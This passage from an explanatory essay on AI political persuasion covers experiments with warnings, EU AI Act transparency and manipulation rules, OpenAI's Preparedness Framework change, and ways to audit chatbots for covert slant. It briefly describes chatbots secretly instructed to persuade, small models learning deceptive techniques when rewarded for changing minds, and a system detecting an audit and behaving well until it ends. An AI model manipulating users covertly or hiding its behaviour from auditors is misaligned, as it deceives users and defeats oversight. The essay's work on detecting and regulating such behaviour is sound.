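None of these experiments put a leader's endorsement directly against a chatbot's arguments. The nearest test is *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), which examined whether a chatbot's corrections are less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. The study recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds with truthful arguments over three rounds of conversation.

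Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from text slanted towards the opposing party. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Democrats saw him with Trump, and Republicans with Nancy Pelosi. On a five-step scale, belief fell by 1.20 steps without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one, a reduction in persuasion of

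(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28 per cent

The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. Participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back harder, which suggests the warning had put them on the defensive. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, nor was it limited to the strongest partisans.

Leaders already make such accusations. Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an executive order against "woke" AI. But nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's persuasive effect remained after the strongest warning, which came from researchers. The same warning might work better from a trusted leader, or people might discount it as self-serving.

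For now, chatbots seem to benefit from a reputation for neutrality that leaders lack. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing policy positions when told the message came from AI, partly because they thought AI was unbiased and was not trying to persuade them. Leaders' endorsements can repel people outside their own party. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, endorsements by partisan figures often reduced Americans' overall intention to get vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarised them. Expert guidance and non-partisan information often helped and rarely divided people. A leader's word is thus much more useful for keeping supporters together than for winning over anyone else.

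### Where the influence is going

The case that influence is passing to AI companies is strongest for the work editors used to do in choosing what voters read. When an editor chose which speeches to print, readers could see the choice on the page and buy another newspaper. A chatbot that lists one candidate's positions on immigration and finds none for her opponent makes a similar choice, often by accident, and the voter may not notice that anything is missing. Vargiu and Nai think the question of who controls this capacity is fundamental for lawmakers. But a company that wants to change minds in a chosen direction faces the same obstacles that made Velez and colleagues' hidden instructions fail, and the public trusts chatbots less than the news.

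Online personalities are more likely to have gained the trust that newspapers have lost, because followers know who is speaking and often share that person's politics. Gallup's question covers newspapers, television and radio, so someone who distrusts all three but trusts a favourite podcaster counts as distrustful. AI may help online personalities without replacing them, since the Rybar posts suggested that easily produced text is most useful to someone who already has an audience.

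Political leaders and the press may have lost much of their influence without anyone else gaining it. Most of the fall in trust came before people had chatbots to trust instead, and a growing share of people barely follow the news from any source. Someone who has stopped paying attention to politics altogether is hard for a party leader, an editor or a chatbot to influence.

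## What remedies does each view support, and do they work?

People who disagree about the danger of AI persuasion also favour different remedies. Harari wants a legal ban on bots posing as people. Those who fear that AI strengthens its owners want limits on what owners can do and independent oversight of them. Sceptics put more weight on protecting the institutions people still trust, and optimists want models that stick to the truth. The European Union has made some of these ideas law, and researchers have tested others.

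### Bots that pose as people

Harari's 2023 essay called for a law that would make AI disclose that it is AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains a version of this rule. Companies that supply chatbots must design them so that users learn at the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers only systems built for genuine two-way exchange, and only where the AI communicates with the person directly.

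An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about politics, health or similar matters has a separate duty to label it, unless a knowledgeable person has reviewed the substance or an editor controls it. A spell-check does not count as review. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Article 50 also requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. In July 2026 the European Union amended the law to give companies four more months, until 2 December 2026, to do this for systems already on the market. The amendment did not postpone the duty to identify chatbots.

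Disclosure probably does little to make a chatbot less persuasive in conversation. Participants in the experiments on conspiracy theories and presidential candidates knew they were talking to an AI, and the AI still changed their minds. Disclosure would do more against fake majorities. If the 12 fake residents in the high street discussion had to identify themselves as machines, readers would count 8 supporters among 20 real people.

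But someone running a covert campaign is unlikely to obey such a rule, and some uses fall outside it. When a worker pastes a chatbot's replies into a forum, readers don't interact with the AI directly, so the duty to identify chatbots does not seem to apply. The labelling duty may not apply either if the worker properly reviews each post. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a resident who invented 12 neighbours as a hobby would have no duties under it, but a property developer who did the same for business would.

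### Warning people before a conversation

Labelling a chatbot as an AI does not tell users that somebody may have instructed it to change their minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, that the models may emphasise one side of an issue, and that they can sound confident without being accurate or balanced.

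Two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans compared people who read the warning with people who did not. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The chatbot argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle.

The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent, with a margin of error from about 37 to 60 per cent. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, and this made no detectable difference. That is encouraging, because nobody could tell users which side a chatbot would take if its owner was hiding its aim.

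The reduction is smaller when measured in points. Views moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the warning lowered the change by an average of 2.1 points, which is a quarter rather than a half. The two calculations probably differ because the chatbots moved people much further on some topics than on others, and averaging percentages gives the topics different weights. Participants also read the warning just before a single conversation, and people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

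### Whether warnings weaken accurate corrections

A warning that makes people resist all chatbots equally could leave the public worse informed. Suppose 90 people discuss a vaccine with an accurate chatbot, which moves each of them 10 points towards the truth, and 10 people talk to a dishonest one, which moves them 10 points away. The overall gain is

90 × 10 − 10 × 10 = 800 points

If a warning halves both effects, the gain becomes

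90 × 5 − 10 × 5 = 400 points

The warning has protected the 10 people who met the dishonest chatbot, but the other 90 have learned less. A warning like this improves beliefs overall only if dishonest chatbots do more harm than accurate ones do good, or if it makes people resist dishonest chatbots more than accurate ones.

Orchinik and Rand leave this question to future research. The best evidence comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison. Their strongest warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made its economic corrections 28 per cent less effective, and a milder version that left out OpenAI's Sam Altman made them 23 per cent less effective. A third group read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and that people should not treat them as a final authority on contested issues, but this notice had no detectable effect.

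General caution may therefore weaken accurate corrections less than a partisan accusation does. But the even-handed notice did not mention that someone might have told the AI to persuade, and that information may be why Orchinik and Rand's warning worked. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand warned some participants that an AI would try to change their minds, and the AI still substantially reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. Warnings may weaken arguments about contested policies more than factual corrections, but none of these experiments gave the same warning before both kinds of message.

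The partisan warnings also show that critics can easily discredit an accurate chatbot without lying. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and real photographs. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Some suspicion is reasonable, since *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for more varied chatbots, reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average. Such distrust matters to optimists because an accurate chatbot will correct fewer people if they think it is on the other side.

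### What a regulator must prove under Article 5

The AI Act goes beyond disclosure in Article 5, which bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The ban took effect in February 2025 and carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Guidelines from the European Commission set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
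2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

For the ban to apply, there must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. Ordinary persuasion remains legal. The ban doesn't require intent, so it can cover a model that learned deceptive techniques because they improved its performance in training, as happened when Wei and colleagues rewarded small models only for changing minds.

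A chatbot that lied to a diabetic to sell her a fake cure, and got her to stop taking insulin, would fit all four conditions. The ban is much harder to apply to politics. Suppose a company, like Velez and colleagues, secretly had its chatbot argue about basic income. The hidden aim might count as manipulative, but the guidelines require a substantial effect on behaviour, and eight weeks of this in their study changed attitudes very little. The guidelines also list the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. A changed opinion about basic income is none of these, and a changed vote usually isn't either, although wider harm to society can add to the other harms.

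Selective use of true facts could count as deceptive in some cases. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the buyer's decision. By contrast, a chatbot that accidentally gives a wrong polling date may fall outside the ban if its supplier has warned users and taken precautions, though the guidelines are stricter about systems meant for elections.

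These interpretations are provisional. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The court has had little opportunity to rule. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

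### What OpenAI stopped tracking

AI companies can also restrict persuasion themselves. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks from new models, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said at the time that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It could therefore have withheld a model for being too persuasive.

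In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now concentrates on three areas of capability, including biological and chemical ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by setting rules for how its models behave, restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse.

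The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had also left persuasion off the list of risks it would merely research. Later experiments give each side some support. They leave little doubt that persuasion is plausible and measurable, but its effects usually fade, so they are harder to call irreversible.

The replacement measures have had some effect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes preventing serious harm among its goals, and its October version postdates the change. GPT-5.2, unlike other companies' models, mostly resisted when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories. OpenAI's investigators have also exposed several influence operations. But these measures mainly control what customers do, and they would not reassure someone worried about what OpenAI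 itself might do, because the company writes the rules for its models and can change them.

### Asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly

Outsiders can look for a covert change without the company's help. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that detect when a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same prompts. Because a chatbot's replies vary, an auditor has to ask each question many times. Suppose a chatbot, asked which jobs are safe from automation, mentions basic income in 4 of 100 replies one month and 20 of 100 the next. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries.

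Such a result shows that something changed, but not why. The company may have updated the model for unrelated reasons, or the news may have changed what the chatbot finds when it searches the web. *The New York Times* could attribute Grok's slant to the chatbot's instructions because it had a version without them for comparison.

An audit can also miss a real change. The altered chatbot in the basic income experiment raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. If an auditor held ordinary conversations with it, the chance of seeing at least one mention would be

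1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50 per cent after 20 conversations, and 1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97 per cent after 100

A fixed list of questions about abortion and immigration might never trigger a mention, no matter how often the auditor repeats it. The auditor has to guess the right subject or ask about many subjects.

An auditor could also miss persuasion that pushes users in opposite directions. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against basic income to its supporters and for it to its opponents, so an average over both groups could look balanced. A company could infer users' views from their past conversations, so an auditor with a new account might not see the arguments those users get. The researchers also had a second model check whether each mention sounded natural, and they removed a reply's closing paragraph if a mention there seemed forced. A company could use the same filter to make its changes harder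 to spot.

Auditors could also replay conversations donated by volunteers, which would cover subjects people really raise and include users with different opinions. Velez and colleagues used a similar method to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to argue its assigned side. They replayed participants' earlier conversations under the persuasive instructions and counted the replies that argued that side. The audit would still fail if the system detected the test and behaved well until it ended. It would also reveal little about a slant the model had from the start, because auditors would have no earlier answers to compare.

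Regulators can examine a system more directly. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that since August the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from suppliers of general-purpose models and get access to the models to evaluate them. The July amendment also put the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it starts with the risk assessments and audits that EU law already requires of the platforms. Grok's replies on X are an obvious candidate for this supervision.

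Giving people a choice of chatbots might limit any one owner's influence, even if nobody detects a slant. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* suggests that encountering varied chatbot personas could help people form their own judgements, but says that researchers have hardly studied this. Several personas from one company would still share an owner, so chatbots from competing companies would offer better protection.

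### Reliable sources for people and machines

The sceptics' argument supports spending less effort on chatbots and more on newspapers, election offices and other institutions that people rely on. If persuasion is difficult but trust is falling, a council that answers residents' questions correctly may do more good than a warning on a chatbot. This is hard to test experimentally because researchers can't randomly assign countries a trustworthy press.

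Funding newspapers could improve the answers chatbots give, even to people who never read a newspaper. Alyukov and colleagues traced false answers to subjects on which reliable sources had published little. A reporter who covers the local council, or an election office that posts its deadlines clearly, gives chatbots accurate information to draw on. Funding would not necessarily restore trust in newspapers, since the decline in trust has causes other than chatbots.
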